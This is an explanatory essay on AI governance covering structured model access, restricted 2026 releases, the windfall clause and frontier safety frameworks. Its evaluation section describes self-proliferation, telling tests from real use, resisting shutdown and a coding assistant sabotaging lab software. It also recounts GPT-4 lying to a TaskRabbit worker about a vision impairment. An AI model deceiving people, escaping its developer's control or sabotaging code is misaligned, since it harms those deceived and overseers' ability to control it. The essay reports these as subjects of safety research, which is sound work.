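*Sharing Powerful AI Models* was more original when it proposed things companies had not yet done. Shevlane wanted outside researchers to be able to study a model's internal workings without getting a copy of it. A researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer could run it and send back the results. Trusted researchers could also have logins that gave them deeper access than customers had. Companies could offer snapshots of a model from earlier in its training, so that researchers could see how its abilities and faults had developed. Shevlane also suggested that a neutral third party could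 take over decisions about what to allow, and that governments might eventually set some of the rules.

### Power, scrutiny and money

Structured access could make the provider too powerful, as the 2018 report had warned. Shevlane accepts this, but doubts that publishing models would spread power as widely as people assume. Anyone who downloads a model can use it but gains no say in how others use it, and the main beneficiaries may be people who are already powerful. He compares AI with handcuffs, which help the police much more than anyone else, however widely they are sold. Similarly, an employee can't easily use AI surveillance on the boss.

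This is a good reply to the claim that open release is democratic, but users of a company's API have no say either. Shevlane's remedy is regulation or an independent body, but neither oversaw OpenAI when it wrote the rules for GPT-3. OpenAI could also change those rules whenever it liked. In 2021 it wanted to stop customers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, though one limited to mathematics was probably acceptable. In 2022 it released an open-ended chatbot of its own, ChatGPT.

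Outsiders also find it harder to check a model that they cannot download. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, looked at how much this mattered in practice. They reviewed published safety research to see what kinds of access it had relied on, then interviewed researchers about what they needed. They distinguished five kinds:

1. Sampling: sending the model prompts and reading its answers, perhaps with the probabilities it gave to other possible words.
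2. Fine-tuning: training the model further on new material.
3. Inspecting: looking at the numbers inside the model as it works.
4. Modifying: changing those numbers to see what happens.
5. Background information: the training data, the model's design, and related models of different sizes.

Companies already sold access to sample from their models, which was enough for many tests of what a model can do. It was not enough for researchers who study how models work internally, because they often have to both inspect and modify the models. Some researchers had dropped projects, including work on behavior that appears only in the most capable models, because they could not get access to a suitable one. Others could run their experiments but could not explain the results, because the company had not said how it built the model.

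Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" for trusted researchers rather than full publication. It would offer fine-tuning, word probabilities, related models, more information about how the company made the model, and a promise not to change or remove the model halfway through a study. This is close to what Shevlane had proposed, and both authors had ties to GovAI. They still had to ask for it in October 2023, which suggests that companies had adopted the parts of structured access that suited them faster than the parts that mainly helped outsiders. OpenAI had started an academic access program for GPT-3 in 2020, but at first it accepted very few of the tens of thousands of applicants.

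A company that keeps its model private can charge for every use and make it harder for others to compete, so a cynic would say that structured access is just a way of selling software online. The best reply is that the control has done some good. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines.

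That still doesn't show why OpenAI chose to offer a service. Money alone could explain that choice, but it explains the vetting less well. OpenAI turned away uses that people would have paid for, and Robin thought it was rare for a company to review its customers' applications so closely. Concern about misuse probably influenced the conditions OpenAI set for customers more than its decision to sell access.

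### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it judged the increase in capability too large for general release. The model was so good at understanding and changing complex software that it had already found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. Anthropic offered it to about 150 organizations through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic imposed this limit voluntarily, whereas the US government ordered the limits that came later that year.

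Simon Willison, an independent software developer who was not among the chosen partners, wrote that he could accept the decision. He found the security risks credible and thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. The partners seem to have used that time, since they had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their systems by June, according to TechSpot.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, went to the Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biologists. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind.

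Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic can block a request to the public version about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass it to an older, weaker model. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also keeps a record of all traffic for 30 days. Shevlane had listed the loss of privacy from such monitoring among the problems to solve.

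All this closely resembles the "tiered access for different types of actors" in Shevlane's paper. But Anthropic could have come up with the idea without the paper, because computer security researchers have long told software makers about flaws privately so that the makers can fix them before criminals find out. OpenAI mentioned this custom in 2024, when it suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to models that could help hackers. It has since introduced vetted access for cybersecurity users.

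Commercial convenience explains the Mythos restriction less well than it explains the GPT-3 service. Anthropic charged its partners $25 for every million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million the model generated, but it would have had far more customers without the restriction. It got a good deal of publicity, and a reputation for having a model too powerful to sell can help business, but it still gave up two months of sales to those customers.

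### The return of open models

Controlled access works only while nobody publishes a comparable model. OpenAI learned this with GPT-2, and in Shevlane's interviews Robin already worried that an open version of GPT-3 would let people avoid OpenAI's rules. Since then, several companies have published the weights of powerful models, which are the files needed to run them. Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that came close to OpenAI's best.

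Fortune (2025) reported that Altman conceded that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead, and said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the software company Databricks, attributed the change to commercial motives. He thought profits were moving from models to the products that companies build with them, and that an open model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or the API. If he is right, OpenAI released gpt-oss partly for commercial reasons, which had also contributed to its decision to restrict access to GPT-3.

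OpenAI controlled access to its own best models, but it had never asked for a law against open ones. In its 2024 comments to the government, it said that the best American AI ecosystem would include both open models and services. It also thought that developers of the most expensive models should check for catastrophic risks before any kind of release, and it noted that users can often strip the safeguards from an open model.

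In late 2026 the strongest open models are Chinese and some months behind the best American ones. Anthropic's partners therefore probably have only months to fix their software before anyone can download a model as capable as Mythos Preview. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 gave about as much time.

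## What was the windfall clause, and did any lab sign one?

A windfall clause would oblige a lab to give away some of its money. This makes it a better test than selling model access, which earns a lab money, of whether governance researchers could get companies to act against their commercial interests. No frontier lab appears to have signed one, although OpenAI helped pay for the main report on the idea, and the report's lead author was working there when it came out.

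Bostrom suggested the clause in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought the benefits of superintelligent AI should go to all of humanity, and that firms could accept this without giving up ordinary profits. A firm would pay its shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above that among everyone in the world. Signing would cost almost nothing, because hardly any firm would earn that much. He thought states could make a similar promise about anything they produced beyond, say, 90% of the world's output.

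In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) turned this suggestion into a detailed proposal, with a payment schedule, a legal analysis and sketches of the bodies that might receive the money. They worried that AI might replace most human work while the profits went to the shareholders of a few firms. But they wrote that they were not very confident anyone should adopt the clause.

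### How much a firm would owe

"The Windfall Clause" defines a windfall as annual pre-tax profits, for a single firm, of about 1% or more of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A simpler threshold, fixed in dollars, might look modest in the much larger economy that advanced AI could create.

They offered these rates as an illustration:

| Profits as a share of GWP | Share the firm gives away within that band |
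|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

The bands work like income tax bands, so each rate applies only to the profits inside its band. A firm with profits of 2% of GWP would owe:

- nothing on the first 0.1% of GWP
- 1% of the next 0.9%, which is 0.009% of GWP
- 20% of the remaining 1%, which is 0.2% of GWP

The total is 0.209% of GWP, or a little over 10% of the firm's profits. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the firm would earn about $2.4 trillion and give away about $250 billion.

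The 1% rate is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. "The Windfall Clause" recommends starting at that level because recipients could practise with small sums, and because a firm that had been paying for years would struggle to argue in court that it had never meant to be bound. Total payments also rise smoothly with profits, so a firm would never be better off earning less.

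No AI company is close to the 1% threshold. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of GWP, and *The Windfall Clause* identified only one firm above 0.1%, the Saudi state oil company. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, made about $120 billion before tax in 2024 and more in 2025. The 2024 figure was just over 0.1% of GWP, so Alphabet would have owed around $100 million. To reach the 1% threshold today, a company would have to earn about $1.2 trillion in a year, which is about two thirds of Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading.

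### Who would hand out the money

The firm would sign a contract with a "distributor", an outside body that receives the money and spends it. O’Keefe and colleagues wanted distributors to be effective, accountable and legitimate, and also acceptable to the firms. These aims conflict. For example, money usually does the most good in the poorest countries, but people elsewhere might object to receiving nothing. The authors sketched three possible distributors:

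- A **Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund** would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to find the most cost-effective projects. Its managers would live in different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own.
- A **Windfall Trust** would have everyone alive as an equal beneficiary. It could pay people directly or invest for those who come later.
- An **AI for Good Fund** would pay teams to use AI on problems such as poverty and disease, and an oversight body would move money between them.

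An organization now uses the second name, Windfall Trust, although no lab has yet had a windfall to give it. The organization publishes a fortnightly newsletter on AI economics and policy.

*The Windfall Clause* proposes replacing the clause with a fair global tax on the profits if governments ever agree on one. But it describes such a tax as unlikely to be politically possible, and a national tax would mostly benefit the country where the firm was based.

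### Why the authors thought it was legal

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires directors to act in the company's interests. Directors can still give to charity, because courts usually trust their judgment that the goodwill is worth the money. But the gifts must be reasonable, and Delaware courts have used as a guide the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate donations, which is 10% of taxable income. A windfall payment could easily exceed that.

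O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm signs. They imagine a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting future payments at 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance that the firm never pays anything, they put the expected cost at about $650 million. For comparison, the drug company Gilead, the most generous corporate donor of 2015, gave about $450 million that year.

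*The Windfall Clause* compares the clause to share options. In 2005 Facebook, which had recently been valued at about $100 million, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually made him more than $5 billion before tax. $5 billion would have been absurd pay for the head of a $100 million company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

*The Windfall Clause* argued that signing could also benefit the firm by helping it recruit idealistic researchers and making governments less likely to tax it heavily or seize it. It cited a precedent from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière had made a fortune from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, the company offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

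This legal argument works best while a windfall is a remote possibility. As a firm's prospects improve, the promise becomes more expensive, so the firm's directors have less reason to sign and find it harder to defend signing. The authors knew this and called the project time-sensitive. Investors now value Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars, so its directors would find it harder to argue that the promise costs next to nothing than they would have in 2021, when the company was new.

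### Would it work?

Economists who dislike taxes on company profits because they discourage investment would dislike the clause for the same reason. If a project returned 20% before tax, and the firm paid a quarter of that in tax and half under the clause's top rate, only a 5% return would be left. Under the clause's 20% rate, 11% would be left, which may still be too little for a risky project. Investors might also prefer a rival that had not signed, so the clause could help the less generous firm win.

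O'Keefe and colleagues took the point about rivals seriously. They suggested that a firm could give the distributor shares instead of cash, and raise money by selling new shares with a stronger claim on the profits. This would reassure new investors, but if the clause did not cover the profits on new shares, a startup could sign early and then sell so many new shares that the clause covered almost none of its profits. O'Keefe later accepted that the clause would discourage some innovation, but thought its benefits probably outweighed this.

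Larks (2023), a pseudonymous writer on a forum for effective altruists, raised a different problem in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*. Larks argued that the clause would take profits from a broad group of shareholders, including pension savers, and let chief executives decide how to spend them. They couldn't buy yachts with the money, but they could spend it on political causes, which many technology billionaires care about more. This would make winning the race to build advanced AI an even bigger prize, and losing to a rival with opposite politics even worse.

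Under the original proposal the money would go to an outside distributor, as a reader pointed out. Larks replied that the target was what attempts at the clause looked like in practice, and that managers would still have a lot of say in how any trust was set up. The best remedy in the post is for all firms to agree on the same recipients in advance. Larks considered equal payments to everyone, the United Nations, and a bank account that nobody ever touches, and liked none of them much. (The post's stated favorite is "Give it to me".)

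A firm that earned a windfall might also refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues have good answers to the simpler ways of avoiding payment. The clause could count the profits of subsidiaries, and if the firm sold its AI to a company that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit. But a firm earning 1% of the world's output would be one of the most powerful organizations on Earth, and might be able to bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest making the firm pay the distributor's legal costs and give the distributor any AI that would help the firm in court, but they concede that they cannot guarantee the rule of law would survive.

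### A model in which firms want to sign

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack argue that firms could gain from the clause because it would make a race between them safer. They adapt an earlier model by Bostrom and two colleagues. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster harms all the firms equally.

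The firms' "enmity", *e*, measures how much they mind losing. At 0, a firm is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and at 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If the leading firm is ahead of the next by a capability gap of *Δ*, and everyone knows this, its best choice of safety is:

safety = *Δ* / *e* (up to a maximum of 1)

So firms take more risks when the race is close and when they hate to lose.

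Now suppose the winner must donate a share *τ* of its prize, and let *d* measure how much the firms dislike the recipients, on the same scale as enmity. Losing matters less, because part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. The effective enmity falls to:

*e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

For example, if the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.25 without a clause, so there is a 75% chance of disaster. If firms promise half the prize to causes they mostly like (*d* = 0.2), effective enmity falls to about 0.44 and safety rises to 0.45. On a scale where disaster is worth 0 and a safe win without donations is worth 1, the winner's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41 and a loser's from 0.05 to about 0.23. Even the winner gains, because it values most of what it gives away and a safe win is almost twice as likely.

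Bova and colleagues found that firms benefit from a windfall clause under a wide range of conditions, especially when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to back out when they learn who is ahead. But the donations have to be large to make the race much safer. Under the 2020 rates, a firm with profits of 2% of GWP would give away about a tenth of them, which in the same example raises safety from 0.25 to 0.27. To remove the risk entirely, firms would have to pledge about 79%.

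The model also helps to test Larks's argument. If the winner can spend the donations on its own favorite causes, and its rivals dislike those causes as much as they dislike the winner, the clause changes no one's payoff and the race stays just as dangerous. The clause would make the race more dangerous only if chief executives cared more about money they can direct themselves than about profits for their shareholders, which is plausible for some of them.

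A bigger practical problem is that everyone has to join. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only once all competitors have signed, which today would include the Chinese developers.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI had closer ties to the 2020 report than any other lab. O'Keefe and colleagues list it among their funders, along with Open Philanthropy, the European Research Council and two nonprofits concerned with large-scale risks. The report gives an OpenAI email address for O'Keefe, who planned to spend the following months discussing the idea with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI.

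OpenAI had already limited its investors' profits in March 2019, before the report came out, so the report cannot explain that decision. OpenAI had been a nonprofit and needed far more money than donors would give, so it set up a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. O'Keefe and colleagues cite this cap as a precedent for the windfall clause. Bostrom's book came before both and may have had some influence on the cap, since Altman had praised it on his blog in 2015, but that praise is weak evidence.

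Unlike a windfall clause, the cap limited what each investor could receive, regardless of how OpenAI's profits compared with the world economy. Investors gave up everything above the limit, whereas the 2020 rates would take 20% or 50%. The excess went to OpenAI's own parent rather than to an independent distributor.

In May 2025 Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when it seemed one company might dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many good AI companies. That October OpenAI replaced the capped-profit structure with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

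The foundation probably does better under this arrangement if OpenAI is only moderately successful, because it owns a quarter of the company from the start. If OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is the situation Bostrom proposed the windfall clause for, investors do better because their returns are no longer capped.

The foundation's right to extra shares is the nearest thing to a windfall clause at any frontier lab. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a version in which a firm issues shares to a nonprofit once the firm's profits or market value pass a certain level. But OpenAI's announcement did not say how many extra shares the foundation would get. The foundation also controls the company, so it is hardly an outside party that could hold OpenAI to a promise.

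### Did any lab sign one?

No frontier lab has announced signing a windfall clause. In March 2023, Larks knew of no firm that had both made a similar commitment and created a legally binding trust to receive the money. That is one well-informed person's impression, but a lab that had signed would have had a strong reason to say so, since good publicity was one of the main benefits of signing.

Anthropic's founders have made a different kind of promise. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of them had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledges don't depend on Anthropic earning 1% of the world's output, so they may well produce more money than a windfall clause would. But they bind the founders, not the company. Other shareholders can keep all their gains, and the founders can choose the causes.

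### The labs' proposals in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published ideas for sharing the wealth from AI, but left most of the work to governments. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era (1)* (2026) dates OpenAI's policy document to April 6. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes its main proposal, a "Public Wealth Fund" that would benefit every citizen, including people with no investments. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also suggested higher capital gains taxes on top earners, corporate taxes on earnings from AI and trials of a four-day week. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

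OpenAI later discussed giving the Trump administration a 5% stake in the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported in July that the talks were at an early stage and that political pressure was rising. Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) put OpenAI's valuation at $850 billion, so the stake would have been worth about $42 billion. Stan noted that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in AI companies, and the American Action Forum, a think tank, wrote that Congress would at least have to create a fund to hold them.

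A gift like this would cost OpenAI more than signing a windfall clause, because it would lose the shares immediately rather than only if it became extremely profitable. But OpenAI also had more reason to offer something. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the leading AI companies, and on June 18 he introduced a bill to tax them in shares, as the LPE Project describes. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that firms without a windfall clause might face demands to tax or seize their wealth after a windfall, but the demands came long before one.

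Anthropic (2026) published its Economic Policy Framework in June, alongside proposals on AI safety. It ties the government's response to unemployment:

1. **At about 5%**, the government should give more Americans investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies.
2. **At about 10%**, it should expand unemployment insurance and support for people who have lost their jobs.
3. **Above historical peaks**, it may need new taxes, such as levies on the use of AI, and new ways to share the money, such as a basic income or a national fund that invests in AI.

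Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for the last of these. It accepts that AI companies with "transformative returns" have an obligation to see that others share in them, and says it will pay its "fair share", but doesn't say how much that is. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that in a blog post the same month, Amodei called more directly for taxes on AI companies to pay for a basic income.

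The firm commitments are much smaller. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* promises $200 million for research on economic policy and $150 million for a fellowship program. It also says the company prefers laws to promises because voluntary action cannot hold every company to the same standard. This is a fair point, similar to the worry that rivals would refuse to sign a windfall clause. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which pays nothing extra until Congress acts, while a windfall clause would bind it as soon as it signed.

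The proposals are also narrower than a windfall clause because they would mainly benefit Americans. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* makes this criticism of public stakes in AI companies and adds that a government that owns part of a lab may be reluctant to regulate it. The newsletter also raises the possibility that most of the profits will go to chipmakers or to businesses that use AI, in which case shares in the labs would be the wrong thing to own. A windfall clause that only the labs had signed would have the same weakness.

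## How did dangerous-capability evaluations become company policy?

Within about a year of the main paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, all three frontier labs had published plans for testing their models and acting on the results, though none signed a windfall clause. The plans have various names but are usually called "frontier safety frameworks". ARC Evals, the small nonprofit now called METR, ran some of the first tests and proposed that companies promise in advance what they would do if a model turned out to be dangerous. The companies kept the right to set the limits, and they have since changed several of them.

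### The argument for testing

By 2023 developers routinely tested their models for bias, truthfulness and toxic language. Shevlane and colleagues wanted them to test also for abilities that could contribute to a disaster, such as one that killed tens of thousands of people or did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Developers train general-purpose systems without choosing all of their abilities, so a model may turn out to be good at hacking even though nobody wanted it to be.

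The paper covers nine dangerous abilities, including obvious ones such as hacking, deception and helping to make weapons. Others matter mainly if the model itself is the source of harm. These include "situational awareness", which covers telling a test apart from real use, and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes from its developer's computers, earns money and rents servers to run more AI systems. A model can be dangerous without every ability an attack requires, because a user can supply the missing ones or hire somebody who has them.

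Testers would also need to find out whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. They might check, for example, whether it resists being shut down or pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it. Shevlane and colleagues called this "alignment evaluation" and expected it to be the harder job. A chatbot's claim that it doesn't mind being switched off is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. They therefore suggested, as a cautious rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or badly aligned.

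The results would then feed into decisions about training, release and security:

- **Training.** Before a large training run, the developer would test smaller models and try to predict what the bigger one could do. If the results were worrying, it could delay or pause the run, change its methods or settle for a weaker model.
- **Release.** The developer could restrict a worrying model or hold it back. It would keep testing after release, because users discover new things that a model can do. Even a model for internal use might need tests first, since a coding assistant at an AI lab could slip flaws into the lab's own software.
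- **Security.** A dangerous model would need stronger protection against thieves and disloyal employees, and against the model itself.

Shevlane and colleagues advised developers not to promise customers or investors a release date, so they could delay it if necessary. They also wanted independent auditors to do some of the testing, though they admitted that few such auditors existed. They did not say how good at designing weapons a model would have to be before its developer should stop, so each company had to decide that itself.

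### The first tests

ARC Evals was already testing models when the paper came out. It had early access to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and wanted to know whether a model could survive on its own by getting money, copying itself and avoiding shutdown. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the versions of GPT-4 that ARC Evals tested were ineffective at this.

In one famous episode, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that people at ARC had given the model a lot of help. So GPT-4 could make up a good lie, but this is not evidence that it could have run the scheme by itself.

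*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) describes the ARC Evals team's method for testing a set of abilities the team called "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A program gives the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of actions it can take. The model picks an action, the program carries it out and reports what happened, and the model picks again. A person watches and can step in. The team built four simple agents this way and gave them 12 tasks, but the agents could finish only the easiest ones.

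These results were weaker evidence of safety than they may look. ARC Evals had not trained GPT-4 further on the tasks, as a criminal with a stolen copy might. The quality of the surrounding program greatly affected GPT-4's performance, so the program may have caused some of the failures. The GPT-4 that OpenAI released was also better at solving problems than the versions ARC Evals had tested, and could handle longer texts. Kinniment and colleagues did not think their tests could rule out ARA in the next generation of models.

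OpenAI then ran this kind of test itself. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o failed all 100 attempts at replication tasks, although it completed some of the steps. It also failed all ten attempts at a selection of METR's machine-learning tasks.

### From test results to promises

Because a test does little good if the company can ignore the result, ARC Evals proposed the "responsible scaling policy". A company would state which dangerous abilities its current safeguards could handle, test for those abilities, and stop training or releasing more capable models if the abilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle. People who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could still agree on such a policy, because it would require a pause only if the tests showed a need for one.

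Anthropic published the first such policy on September 19, 2023, a week before ARC Evals published a general explanation. Anthropic's policy set out "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The evidence of outside influence is stronger here than for structured access. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework and said it had inspired the company's approach. Anthropic's policy also listed ARA, an unusual term that ARC Evals had introduced publicly only the month before, as one of the triggers for stronger safeguards. But the two groups already had ties, since Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center had worked at OpenAI with several of Anthropic's founders.

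OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Allan Dafoe, who had founded GovAI and co-written the evaluation paper, was one of three people who announced DeepMind's framework. Neither framework came with an acknowledgment as clear as Anthropic's, and by then both companies could simply have copied a competitor.

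Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. They promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explained how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Samsung, IBM, the Korean internet company Naver, the French lab Mistral, the Chinese developer Zhipu and G42 of Abu Dhabi. Few of these had close ties to Oxford or Berkeley, so personal connections don't explain why they signed. Governments had asked them to, and refusing would have been awkward. But the commitments contained much the same combination of tests, thresholds and safeguards that ARC Evals had proposed eight months earlier.

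About a dozen companies had published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline. Some of the other signatories had not.

### How the frameworks treat biological weapons

All three labs worry about a model that helps an amateur make a known biological weapon. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025.

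| | Threshold | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with, say, a science degree to make and use a weapon that could be catastrophic | No fixed test; Anthropic weighs its evaluations and other evidence, and explains its conclusion in a risk report | Software that blocks dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted users, and protection against theft |
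| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Automated tests, then closer study, for example by outside experts | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Google DeepMind | The model significantly helps an actor with few resources, so that a mass-casualty attack becomes substantially easier | "Early warning" tests, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold | No general release until a company body accepts a written argument that it would be safe |

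The thresholds are very similar, and all three depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully". Two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has crossed a threshold. Each company's own employees settle such disagreements.

But the thresholds have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's biological threshold, so it applied the stronger protections. OpenAI took similar precautions in July with a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks online. Both companies still released their models, as their frameworks allowed.

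Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for a model that could substitute for one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could help a well-funded team develop a new weapon at least as deadly as COVID-19. It thinks developers of such models should be able to withstand even well-funded attackers. But Anthropic itself promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on how to detect the threat.

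### How the promises became weaker

Anthropic's first policy was the strictest of the three, and the company loosened it in October 2024. Anthropic no longer thought the level of ARA it had specified was dangerous enough to trigger stronger safeguards automatically, so a model that reached that level would get further tests instead. It also extended the time between full evaluations from three months to six, and replaced tests fixed in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from the threshold.

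Some of these changes were sensible, because nobody had written such a policy before and a test that seemed demanding in 2023 could be useless a year later. Other changes came at suspiciously convenient times. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard no longer had to stop sophisticated employees from stealing the model. Anthropic said that biological misuse by amateurs was more likely to come from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards than from theft.

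Anthropic made the biggest change to its scaling policy on February 24, 2026. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), began with a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its new safety roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

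Anthropic defends this by pointing to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic did not claim that this had happened, only that it was likely enough to prepare for. The argument is serious, but people could have made it just as well in 2023, when the policy's appeal was that one company would go first.

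Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the other, it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have good safeguards, and its own are worse. Neither covers the situation that people worried about a race usually have in mind, in which several companies are close together and some are careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

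OpenAI's framework changed similarly in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. Under the new version, it can release a model with "high" capability if the safeguards are good enough. The old rating already took safeguards into account, so this change is smaller than it sounds. The more important change is a new clause, described in the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), that allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. In February 2025, Google DeepMind had also written that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

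OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the new version as stricter about what counts as minimizing a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, praises the framework for taking more account of misaligned models inside the company, but argues that it isn't much of a commitment because OpenAI does not state how sure it has to be that its safeguards work.

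OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five tests that a risk must now meet, including that its harm is severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI thought persuasion did not meet them. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive", since OpenAI had defined critical persuasion as the ability to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later.

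In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

### What the tests can miss

A developer can run every test in its framework honestly and still miss a capability, because researchers sometimes discover abilities long after a model's release. GPT-3 had been out for many months before anyone showed that it solved problems much better when asked to reason step by step. Shevlane and colleagues used this example in 2023 to warn that a model may fail a test only because the testers didn't know how to bring out the ability.

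Anthropic then made nearly the same mistake. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, including the step-by-step prompting that had worked on GPT-3. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. Anthropic considered the resulting risk minimal, which was probably right for models of that time. It responded mainly by making the policy more flexible and tracking compliance better.

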